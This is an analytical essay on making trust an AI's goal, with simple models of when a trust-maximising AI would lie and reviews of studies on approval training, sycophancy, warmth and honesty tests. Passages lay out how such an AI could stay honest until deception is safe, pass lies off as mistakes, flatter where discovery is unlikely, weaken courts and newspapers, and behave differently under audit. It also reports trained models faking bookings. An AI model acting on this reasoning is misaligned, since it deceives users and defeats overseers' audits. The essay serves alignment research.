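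Using a person's initial standards seems safer, but it can lock those standards in. If a man starts out believing anyone who sounds confident, the AI has a reason to stop him from learning better. The designers could instead use the standards people would have developed without the AI. Those standards are hard to estimate once everyone grows up with the AI, and using them gives it no credit for teaching people to judge better than they would have on their own. Making the AI look only one step ahead removes some of its reasons to influence people, but it can still mislead them with a headline in a single step.

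The most cautious objective lets the AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing. The woman's assistant might also be unable to act, because her old standards favour slow, sourced answers and her new ones favour quick, confident ones.

Later work accepts that AI will influence people and tries to limit how. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that a test based on inaction would often favor inaction. They propose that an AI should improve people's well-being within limits on how far it shifts their preferences and beliefs, how much conflict it creates between their short-term wants and deeper values, and how much they would regret the outcome, judged by their final preferences. The regret limit alone would have the same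 weakness as final standards, so the proposal relies heavily on the limits on influence. The proposal is a mathematical sketch, and designers would still have to decide how much influence is acceptable.

They would also have to decide which changes are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests giving more weight to people's recent choices if their preferences have changed legitimately, and using methods that tolerate noise if their answers merely fluctuate. The woman's new standards seem reasonable if she stopped asking for sources because she had checked two hundred of them and found no mistakes, but not if she stopped because the assistant sounded hurt whenever she asked. A reward function would have to distinguish these two histories.

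### The choices and how they can fail

The table lists the main options for each choice, with one way in which an AI that maximises the reward could go wrong.

| Choice | Options | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whose trust | Everyone alive, clear-minded adults, a fixed list | Critics drop out of the count, or later generations never enter it |
| How to add it up | Sum, average, minimum, square roots | The AI sacrifices a minority, or one sceptic decides everything |
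| Trust in what | One system, all copies, a brand | The AI multiplies copies or buys trusted products |
| Trust to do what | Weight by frequency or by stakes | The AI collects trivial trust, or seeks trust in jobs it does badly |
| On what scale | Equal steps, unequal steps, sums of money | Arbitrary scoring decides which policy wins |
| Which kinds | Add, multiply, take the lower score | The AI works only on the cheaper kind, or seeks affection where nobody wants it |
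| Which signals | Surveys, use, compliance, less checking | Pressure, dependence, obedience, loss of oversight |
| Over what time | A discount factor, a minimum level for living people | The AI confines the living for the sake of later gratitude, or withholds bad news |
| By what means | A list of banned methods, path-specific objectives | The AI uses an unlisted method, or causes harm as a side effect |
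| By whose standards | Initial, current, final, those without the AI | The AI lowers people's standards or keeps them from improving |

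## Whether maximising trust favours honesty or deception

Kirchner and von Wendt hoped that an AI with the right goal would choose honesty without a rule against lying, because honesty would earn it more trust in the long run. Their argument needs five premises:

- Trust is the AI's final goal, so it never reaches a point where it has what it wanted and no longer needs people's trust.
- Trust is slow to gain and quick to lose.
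- People uncover lies sooner or later.
- The AI cares enough about future trust to give up some trust now.
- Honesty can earn a fairly high level of trust, even if lies earn more for a while.

They added that lying gets harder when the liar depends on many people and other AI systems, whereas honesty takes no special skill. But they did not work out how likely discovery must be, or how much the future must count, for honesty to be the better strategy.

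### When a lie pays

A simple model gives rough numbers for the argument. Suppose people trust an honest AI at level h every year. They trust a lying AI at a higher level, d, until they discover that it lies, which happens with probability p each year. After that, their trust in it is r, which is lower than h. The discount factor is γ, as before.

Consider an AI with a clean record that is deciding whether to lie this year. The lie gains it d − h now. If people find out, it loses h − r in every later year, and those losses add up to

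(γ + γ² + γ³ + …)(h − r) = γ(h − r) / (1 − γ)

The AI suffers this loss with probability p, so honesty is better when p times the loss is larger than d − h. Rearranged, this gives

p > ((1 − γ) / γ) × (d − h) / (h − r)

The AI faces the same choice every year, so the same condition determines whether it gains more trust by always being honest or by lying until people find out. The table shows how high p must be if honesty earns trust of 0.6 and lying earns 0.9.

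| Discount factor | Trust falls to 0 after discovery | Trust falls to 0.3 after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 lies unless the chance of discovery is at least 50% a year. With a discount factor of 0.99, a chance of about 0.5% a year is enough to keep it honest, even though lying would then go undiscovered for about two hundred years on average. If the AI keeps half its trust after discovery, it has half as much to lose, so the chance of discovery needed to keep it honest doubles.

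The result also depends on how much trust honesty can earn. Kirchner and von Wendt thought that an honest AI might eventually earn close to 100 per cent trust, but they conceded that its maximum could be lower than what deception achieves in the short term. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold falls from 5.6 to about 0.7 per cent if honesty earns a trust level of 0.85. If honesty earns only 0.3, perhaps because the AI has to tell people things they don't want to hear, the threshold rises to 22 per cent.

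Whenever lying brings more reward than honesty, the threshold is above zero for every discount factor below 1. A more patient AI needs a smaller risk of discovery to keep it honest, but if p is small enough, lying is still the better strategy.

In the model, people can uncover a lie only in the year the AI tells it. But an old lie can surface at any time, which increases the expected loss from a first lie. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, discovery reduces trust to zero, and each hidden lie has a 1 per cent chance of surfacing each year. A first lie gains 0.3 but loses about 0.5 in expected future trust, so an AI with a clean record should not tell it. If the AI already has ten hidden lies, any of them could destroy trust anyway. An eleventh adds only about 0.14 to the expected loss, so the AI should tell it. An AI that told some lies early on, perhaps during training, may therefore have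 a reason to continue.

### An AI that has been honest so far

Kirchner and von Wendt worried that an AI might become so good at deception that people couldn't see through it, just as a dog can't understand its master's tricks. They thought the AI would probably have to be honest for some time before then, and that it was unclear what would make it switch to deception. A commenter answered that it would switch once it could confidently game the measure of trust.

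The model supports the commenter. Suppose p starts at 10 per cent and halves every two years as the AI gets better at lying, while its goal and discount factor stay the same. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no trust left after discovery, p falls below the threshold before the end of the second year. With 0.99, this takes between eight and nine years.

A far-sighted AI would wait somewhat longer before lying, because if it were caught now it would also lose the chance to lie safely later. This makes a record of honesty less reassuring, since an AI that expects to lie one day has an extra reason to behave well until then. Early on, it may act just like an AI that will always be honest.

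The AI may also be able to change p. Kirchner and von Wendt pointed out that a trust-maximizer could make honesty more advantageous by improving education, strengthening law enforcement and fighting disinformation, all of which help people expose liars. They acknowledged that it could also make deception more likely to succeed if it preferred that strategy. A deceptive AI would therefore have a reason to weaken newspapers and courts.

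### How people lose and regain trust

There is good evidence that people often lose trust quickly, but also that some hardly lose it at all. In a study reported in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic asked students how various news reports would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant in their community. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. The only good news that clearly raised trust was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down. The comparison between good and bad news is not entirely fair, because a serious accident is a bigger event than an inspection that finds nothing wrong.

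*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) tested the idea again in a British survey about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall than good news, but mainly among people without a firm opinion. People who were clearly for or against the technology tended to interpret both good and bad news in line with what they already thought.

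This fits the case of followers who stand by a leader after learning that he lied. Whether they excuse the lie or, as von Wendt argued, never relied on his word, he loses little of their trust. If trust falls only from 0.6 to 0.5, the threshold for the risk of discovery is 33 per cent at a discount factor of 0.9. A risk of discovery that would keep an AI honest with strangers might therefore not stop it from lying to users who feel attached to it.

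If von Wendt is right that such followers care mainly about their own interests, lying about whose side the AI is on would still greatly reduce their trust in it. But this only gives the AI a reason to be loyal to them, which is different from being honest with them.

How well trust recovers seems to depend on whether people think they were deceived. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play a repeated trust game with a partner who at first treated them badly. When the partner then behaved well for several rounds, trust recovered. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of good behaviour. A promise to change sped up recovery, but less after deception.

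Whether trust recovers partly or fully matters a great deal to an AI that is deciding whether to lie. Suppose discovery reduces people's trust in the AI to zero, but trust returns to its old level after five years. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises from 5.6 to 13.6 per cent. Laboratory sessions are far too short to show whether people's trust in an AI would recover over five years.

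The experiment also suggests that, if people forgive bad behaviour more easily than deception, a lying AI has a reason to limit the damage by passing its lies off as mistakes. Chatbots make enough real mistakes for this excuse to be plausible. A user who learns that a chatbot invented a court case will probably assume it made a mistake, and nothing in the conversation would show her that it had lied.

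The AI would still lose trust if it used this excuse, because mistakes reduce trust too. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to follow people's trust in an AI over time. A few confident but wrong answers damaged trust, which then recovered very slowly.

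However, an honest AI also makes mistakes, so it can lose trust without lying. Kirchner and von Wendt noted that a rival could also ruin its reputation with false accusations. Suppose an honest AI has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing all of people's trust in these ways. With a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is then the better strategy only if a lying AI's yearly chance of losing that trust is above about 13 per cent. The honest AI has less to protect, because it may lose people's trust anyway. People who want an AI to value honesty should therefore try to avoid punishing it for things it didn't do.

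### Whether people would notice

The argument also requires people to discover the deception, and recent experiments suggest that individual users are poor at noticing when an AI tells them something false. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

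The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. No individual human did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its advantage over debaters they had specially coached disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion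 better than the number of accurate claims.

People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of .05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

This is evidence about errors more than lies, because an AI can get a fact wrong without meaning to deceive. The participants also had little reason to look anything up. But it suggests that people would not spot an AI's lies just by talking to it. They are not much better at spotting other people's lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined more than two hundred studies in 2006 and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

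Later events can also expose a lie, even if the liar's manner doesn't. If a chatbot falsely says that it has booked a train ticket, the passenger finds out at the station, but if it wrongly tells her that she was right in a quarrel with her sister, she may never learn otherwise. Because the risk of discovery is high for some lies and close to zero for others, an AI that weighed each lie separately would tell users the truth about their bookings but flatter them about their quarrels.

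An AI that lies to millions of users has more chances of being caught than any human liar. If it tells a million lies and each has a one-in-a-million chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 63 per cent. This is the best reason to think that a large deception would fail. But one user's discovery does little damage to trust in the AI unless that user can convince others. The AI may also be able to choose whom it lies to. For example, the model that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful encouragement only to the few users who would reward it.

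People with access to many conversations can detect deception more easily than a single user can. Hackenburg's team measured each AI's inaccuracy by checking its claims, although the people who talked to it did not notice the errors. If auditors did this routinely and published what they found, the risk of discovery could be high even if no user ever caught a lie. The students in Slovic's survey seem to have thought similarly about the power plant, since they were impressed by a board that could act on what it found.

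The same research gives some reason to think that an AI's influence on people fades unless it keeps talking to them. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If trust fades in the same way, an AI would have to renew it constantly, and a deceptive one would have to keep telling new lies that could be discovered. However, the experiments measured opinions on political issues, and trust in an AI may fade at a different rate.

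Persuasive skill could also help a liar who has been caught. In a further experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. None of these studies tested whether an AI could talk people out of a well-founded accusation, but these abilities would improve its chances.

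### Training for approval, warmth and agreement

None of the main experiments in this area trained a language model to maximise trust itself. The closest ones rewarded a model for users' approval, made it warmer or made it agree with people more.

In an early demonstration from 2024, Williams and colleagues rewarded a small model for approval. Besides faking bookings and encouraging drug use, the model learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to leave out the dangers when simulated users asked whether to try something harmful. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent them, even when these examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data.

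We can learn little from these results about a patient trust-maximizer, because the training only counted rewards one or two messages ahead. In terms of the model, the discount factor was close to zero, and an AI like that will tell any lie that brings an immediate reward. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became too unstable to show a clear effect. The argument for honesty assumes an AI that gives weight to trust years from now, and their method could not produce one.

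A commenter on the LessWrong post raised the related problem that an AI learning by trial and error might settle on deception because it brings rewards early, and never discover that honesty would have brought more. Von Wendt agreed that this was possible. The fake bookings are a plausible example, since a real customer would find out at the airport, long after the model had received its reward.

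Experiments with real people support the same conclusion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, the training made them more convincing but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often than before.

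OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was too flattering, shows that the problem can reach a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which is close to saying that its discount factor was too low. It noticed the flattery within days because users complained publicly. The case is therefore also evidence that people can catch an AI that flatters them too much, though a slightly less obvious flatterer might have stayed in use for much longer.

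Training a language model to be warm can lead it to state falsehoods, even if nobody rewards it for winning approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer while keeping their content the same. They trained five language models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

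The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

To check that warmth was responsible, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Errors rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell by as much as 13. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop for the smallest model on one test. Warmth training seems to have left the models' knowledge intact but made them less likely to state it. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly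 AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with a program that estimates whether a text sounds more like a friend or a stranger. They did not test whether people trusted the warm models more. If warmth does raise affective trust, as it did in the chatbot experiments by Shang and colleagues, then an AI could gain affective trust by becoming warmer, but also become less accurate. A system rewarded for both affective and cognitive trust would have to balance that gain against the trust it lost through errors, and only the errors that users noticed would count.

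The research on sycophancy did measure trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, first tested 11 language models and found that they approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one of its three experiments, 800 people then discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that took their side and one that took the opposite side.

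People who had talked to the agreeable version rated their own behaviour as about 25 per cent more justified and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more, rating it 8 per cent higher for capability and reliability and 9 per cent higher for moral qualities such as truthfulness and integrity. Their intention to use it again was 13 per cent higher. They described it as "objective" and "honest" about as often as the other group described their version.

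This experiment did not quite test whether people trust flattery more than honesty. According to the preprint, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so both verdicts were set before the user typed anything. An honest adviser would have listened first and sometimes agreed, and people might have trusted it as much as the flattering version. The experiment had no neutral version for comparison, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval.

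The other experiments come closer, because participants imagined themselves as the person in a dispute whom users of an internet forum had judged to be in the wrong. They still placed more trust in the version that sided with them. However, they gave all their ratings straight after one reply or one conversation. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologise may lose a friend, but the experiments ended before such a loss could change participants' opinions of the chatbot.

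The evidence that flattery wins trust in the short term is fairly strong. It is consistent with Kirchner and von Wendt's claim, which was only that honesty might win more trust over a longer period. Testing that claim would take an experiment in which people use an honest or a flattering AI for months, live with the consequences of its advice and can compare their experiences with each other. The experiment would be worth running before anyone builds a system that depends on the answer.

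### Adding a rule of honesty

Kirchner and von Wendt also suggested a stricter goal for an AI, to "maximize the total expected trust in it while always being honest". They thought the honesty requirement might be unnecessary, but it would spare designers from estimating the risk of deception being discovered. They noted that it would need a practical definition of "honest".

AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* describes one way to measure honesty, a test called MASK. The testers first ask a model a neutral factual question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something false. They count it as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts that belief. The test covered 30 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and none stayed honest in more than half of the cases. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. Those models are now old, so newer ones may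 do better or worse.

This definition usefully separates lies from errors. A model that agrees with a sad user that the capital of France is London is lying if it knows the answer is Paris, but mistaken if it believes what it says. The definition would also count the model that invented a booking as lying, if that model had registered the failure.

But this test only covers statements. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, their booking assistant stopped inventing successful bookings and instead asked users, for instance, whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A question can't contradict a belief, so the assistant would pass. Users would also find this tactic harder to notice than a missing ticket. A rule against false statements may therefore push an AI towards ways of misleading people that are less likely to be caught.

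A broader rule could forbid any attempt to give someone a false impression. This would cover the question about the weather, but only if the designers can tell why the assistant asked it, because the same question is helpful when a hurricane is coming.

Training also risks changing what the AI believes, or at least the reasoning it writes out. When Williams and colleagues had their model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But if an AI can come to believe that flattery is good for people, it can flatter them and still obey a rule to say only what it believes.

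If the designers solve these problems and the rule works, the AI can no longer choose the deceptive strategy, so neither the discount factor nor the risk of discovery affects whether it is honest. But the same rule would also make an AI honest if its goal were to sell as many sofas as possible. Most of the safety would then come from the rule, and the designers would have solved a hard part of the problem without relying on trust as an objective.

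The goal of maximising trust might still add to a rule of honesty by giving an AI a reason to be useful, since an AI that never speaks is perfectly honest. It may also give the AI less reason to exploit loopholes in the rule. A sofa seller gains from every misleading phrase the rule allows, whereas an AI that wants lasting trust gains less from such phrases if it expects people to notice them. Where people are unlikely to notice, it would look for loopholes as eagerly as the sofa seller.

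Von Wendt also suggested in the comments that some form of self-regulation could stop the AI from deceiving people for a marginal increase in measured trust. He thought people usually know when they have enough. One way to build this in would be to cap the reward. If honesty earns trust of 0.6 and the AI gets no credit for anything above 0.6, a lie gains it nothing, so even a tiny risk of discovery is enough to keep it honest.

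But the designers would need to know how much trust honesty can earn, which varies from person to person. With a cap of 0.6, the AI has no reason to lie to someone who would trust it that much if it were honest. It can still gain by lying to a sceptic whose trust in an honest AI would be 0.3, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it will do so if the yearly risk of discovery is below 11 per cent. A lower cap for sceptics would reduce this incentive, but it would also give the AI less reason to win them over honestly.

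## Rewarding only trust that is warranted

A cap limits how much an AI can gain from people's trust, whatever their reasons for trusting it. Designers could instead try to reward only warranted trust, which people have because the AI deserves it. They would need to distinguish warranted trust from trust with other causes, since both can produce the same survey answers and behaviour.

### Trust with the right cause

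Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define warranted trust by its cause. They use "contract" to mean a commitment that a user expects the system to keep. For example, a doctor might expect a program to read chest X-rays correctly, or to work equally well for patients of every race. The program is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract, and the doctor's trust is warranted if it results from that ability. Her trust would then change if the program became better or worse at keeping the contract.

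Their example of unwarranted trust involves an attractive interface. Companies with large budgets can afford both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together. But a doctor who trusts the program because its screen looks professional would trust it just as much if an update made the model worse. Her trust is therefore unwarranted even if the program is excellent. For this reason, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

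The definition suggests a test in which researchers measure people's trust, change how trustworthy the system really is, and measure their trust again. Suppose doctors practising on old X-rays have an average trust of 0.8 in a program. The hospital then swaps in a version that looks the same but misses far more tumours. If trust falls to 0.3 over the next few weeks, much of it depended on the program's performance, but if it falls only to 0.75, most of it came from something else.

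The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) amount to this test. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation showed how much this record affected people's reliance on the model's advice.

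When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the model with the good record 67 per cent of the time and the one with the bad record 21 per cent. Without this feedback the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the two models were equally persuasive. By this test, there was a good deal of warranted reliance with feedback and no sign of it without. Participants without feedback could hardly judge the advice for themselves, since a separate group of students had got only 47 per cent of the two-option questions right.

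Whether trust is warranted therefore depends on both the system and what people can find out about it. The experiments also suggest that feedback works mainly by exposing bad advisers. People relied heavily on the model from the start and relied on it less when it proved wrong, but a good record did little to increase their reliance.

### Competence, alignment and evidence

An assistant can fulfil a contract about competence and still serve someone other than the user. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that users are justified in trusting an assistant only if it is both competent and aligned with their values and interests. This requires developers with the skill and the motives to build such an assistant. In one example, a user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but it favours airlines and hotels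 that have paid for access. Her trust might pass the intervention test for competence, because she would stop trusting the assistant if the bookings fell through. But it would fail the test for alignment, because she would trust the assistant just as much whether or not the hotels had paid.

Manzini and colleagues point out that a user's trust can be justified in two senses. The assistant may really be trustworthy, or the user's evidence may give her good reason to think it is. A skilful fraud can meet the second condition without the first. They care most about the first, but since users have to act on evidence, they want developers to provide evidence about the assistant's design and their own practices, with oversight from outside bodies. They add that better evidence reduces the need for trust. If an AI built to seek trust opened its records to inspectors, it might make its users much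 safer without gaining any more of their trust.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill goes further and rejects the aim of increasing trust. In her June 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gives the example of people who lost their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff because they trusted him too much. She would rather people trusted those who are trustworthy and no one else, which requires them to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

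In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill also warns against inferring trustworthiness from levels of trust. The fact that 50,000 people buy a brand of biscuit doesn't show that they are right to buy it. The warning matters for AI because one person's assessment of a system may affect other people's, as *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) proposes. An AI could then impress a few influential users and gain the trust of thousands who had seen no evidence that it was trustworthy.

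### Whether affective trust can be warranted

These accounts fit cognitive trust well, since a track record both causes trust and is evidence that the trust is warranted. It is less clear whether a feeling of being cared for can be warranted. For people, the best argument that it can comes from the philosopher Karen Jones. As Melvin Chen reports her account, trusting someone means being optimistic about their goodwill as well as their competence, and expecting them to be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. If they do have goodwill, the optimism about it is correct.

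The patient who excuses every mistake by her doctor of twenty years may be unwarranted in trusting his competence. But her sense that he cares about her may still be warranted, if she would lose it once she found out he had stopped caring.

Chen extends this to AI by looking for goodwill in the people behind it. Researchers, companies and others have wills of their own, and he suggests treating the whole "AI ecosystem" as what people trust. If a team trains a chatbot to notice distress because they want to help, a user who feels cared for is responding to real goodwill, though she may wrongly attribute it to the chatbot.

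Manzini and colleagues make the best argument on the other side. Like the sceptics about trust in machines, they think AI systems lack motives and commitments, so nothing in them corresponds to the care they display. Developers also have a commercial reason to add human-like features that make users feel the system shares their interests. A company that wishes its users well and one that wants to exploit them could therefore give their chatbots the same gentle manner. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis also side with the sceptics in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*. *Not someone, but something* (2025), on medical AI, holds that people should trust an accountable system that includes the AI, rather than the AI itself.

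The intervention test helps decide between the two views. Suppose a well-meaning company sells its chatbot to a new owner, who trains it to keep lonely people subscribed but doesn't change its voice or manner. If users feel as attached as before, the first company's goodwill did not sustain their trust. I expect many would feel no difference for some time, so Chen's argument shows that goodwill may exist, but not that users' feelings respond to it.

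A chatbot's conduct could still be evidence of goodwill if the company gives something up for it. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) calls one class of cues that designers should look for "expensive". When a chatbot encourages a lonely user to spend the evening with friends, the company gives up some of her business, which an exploitative company would be reluctant to do. Kind words require no such sacrifice, and people seem to discount at least the crudest of them. In *CompanionSim* (2026), chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user were rated lower on both affective and cognitive trust.

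### Penalising the gap

A reward function needs something simpler than an argument about causes. One option is to penalise poor calibration. Let T be how much people trust the AI and W how trustworthy it is, both from 0 to 1. The penalty is

(T − W)²

If T is 0.4 and W is 0.8, the penalty is 0.16. The AI can remove the penalty by showing people that it deserves a trust of 0.8, or by becoming worse until W is 0.4. The second way may be quicker, because trust is slow to build.

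The obvious repair is to reward trustworthiness as well, so that the AI maximises

W − k(W − T)²

where k sets the weight of the penalty. The table shows the reward when people's trust stays at 0.4 and the AI can be as good as 0.8.

| Trustworthiness W | Reward when k = 1 | Reward when k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

With k at 1, the AI earns the most reward by staying at 0.8. With k at 2, it earns the most by dropping to 0.65. In general, the reward is highest when W equals T + 1/(2k), or at the AI's best if it can't reach that level. A k of 0.5 or less never gives the AI a reason to get worse, whatever people's trust, but it penalizes too much trust only weakly. If people trust the AI at 0.9 when it deserves 0.5, a k of 0.5 gives a penalty of only 0.08.

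Even with a safe k, the formula rewards calibrated trust regardless of what caused it. If an attractive interface leads a user to trust a program at 0.8, and the program happens to deserve 0.8, the penalty is zero.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a similar reward to train language models to state how confident they are in their answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and that 1 or 0. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a correct answer gets 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

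The researchers considered the same flaw. A model might deliberately answer wrongly and state a confidence of zero, which would make it perfectly calibrated. They proved that a model gains nothing by doing this. If it has a probability p of being right, it gets the highest average reward by stating p, and that reward is p². An answer with a 0.8 chance of being right gets 0.64 on average, while one that is certainly wrong gets zero.

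The proof only works if the penalty has an upper limit. Logarithmic loss, another common penalty for misplaced confidence, has none. With it, a model with an even chance of being right would average about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and score 0.

A model can't set people's trust the way it sets its own stated confidence, but some of the protection carries over if designers compare trust with single results instead of an average W. Suppose a user gives each answer a 0.4 chance of being right. The penalty is 0.36 when the answer is right and 0.16 when it is wrong. With k at 2, an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time earns 0.16 on average, compared with 0.07 if it drops to 65 per cent. This scheme is safe at every level of trust for any k up to 1, which is twice the limit for the earlier formula.

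Damani and colleagues' method made a model much better at indicating when to doubt its answers, at least on familiar kinds of question. They tested the method on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and checked the answers against reference answers. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same, at 62 and 63 per cent respectively. On six other sets of questions the gap was larger, at 0.21, but still smaller than the 0.46 after correctness-only training.

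### Following good advice and rejecting bad

People also have to use such signals. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers to medical questions with and without a language model's help. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64 per cent of the time when it was right and they had been wrong on their own. They kept their own answer 65 per cent of the time when they had been right and the model was wrong, though the confidence interval for this figure is wide, from 51 to 78 per cent. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one.

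Citations made the physicians trust the model more, but didn't make them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. When a citation supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent, but resisted wrong advice 35 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent. Giving more weight to answers with supporting citations is sensible if those answers are right more often, but an AI rewarded for trust would learn to add a citation to every answer.

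By contrast, the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another experiment that linked source citations to less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Perhaps those participants noticed when a source didn't support the answer, whereas the physicians' figures concern citations that did seem to support it. The review also describes a trial with 400 people that compared a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced excessive reliance in some conditions, but making people more cautious also makes them reject good advice, and the three methods generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

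### The circularity objection

All of these studies used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell good reliance from bad. Designers would likewise have to measure W to tell warranted trust from unwarranted trust. The most serious objection to rewarding warranted trust is that if they can measure W, they can reward the AI for W and leave trust out.

The second half of the objection is slightly too strong, because designers can sometimes change W, as the intervention test requires, without knowing its level. For example, they can make an X-ray program worse by blurring its images. But nobody knows how to halve an AI's loyalty, so the test is least useful for the qualities that are hardest to measure. One reason they are hard to measure, according to O'Neill, is that the untrustworthy have to hide what they are.

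One reply is that trust carries information about values nobody has written down, as von Wendt argued when he defended trust over utility. Suppose the X-ray program scores 0.9 for accuracy, but patients trust it at only 0.5 because it tells them about tumours at midnight, with nobody there to answer questions. Their low trust reflects the bad timing and the lack of support, which the accuracy score doesn't measure. But a calibration penalty treats the gap of 0.4 as an error, and soothing the patients may be an easier way for the program to reduce it than waiting until morning. Designers can learn from the gap only if they investigate it before they train the AI to close it.

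The second reply is that W may be measurable on a sample. If auditors check 1,000 randomly chosen answers from an AI's million and find 90 per cent correct, the true figure is probably within 2 points of that. They could also learn which signs of trust go with correct answers and use those signs to judge the rest. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on a record as trust in the evaluation, and it is warranted only if the tested cases resemble those people will face.

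That condition is hard to meet for rare failures and for an AI that behaves differently when it detects signs of an audit. If one answer in 10,000 is disastrous, a check of 1,000 answers will miss the problem about nine times out of ten. Once the AI is rewarded for eliciting signs of trust, those signs may also stop correlating with correct answers. Audits can also damage what they measure. O'Neill complains of tick-box systems that lead staff to focus on completing forms instead of caring for the patient.

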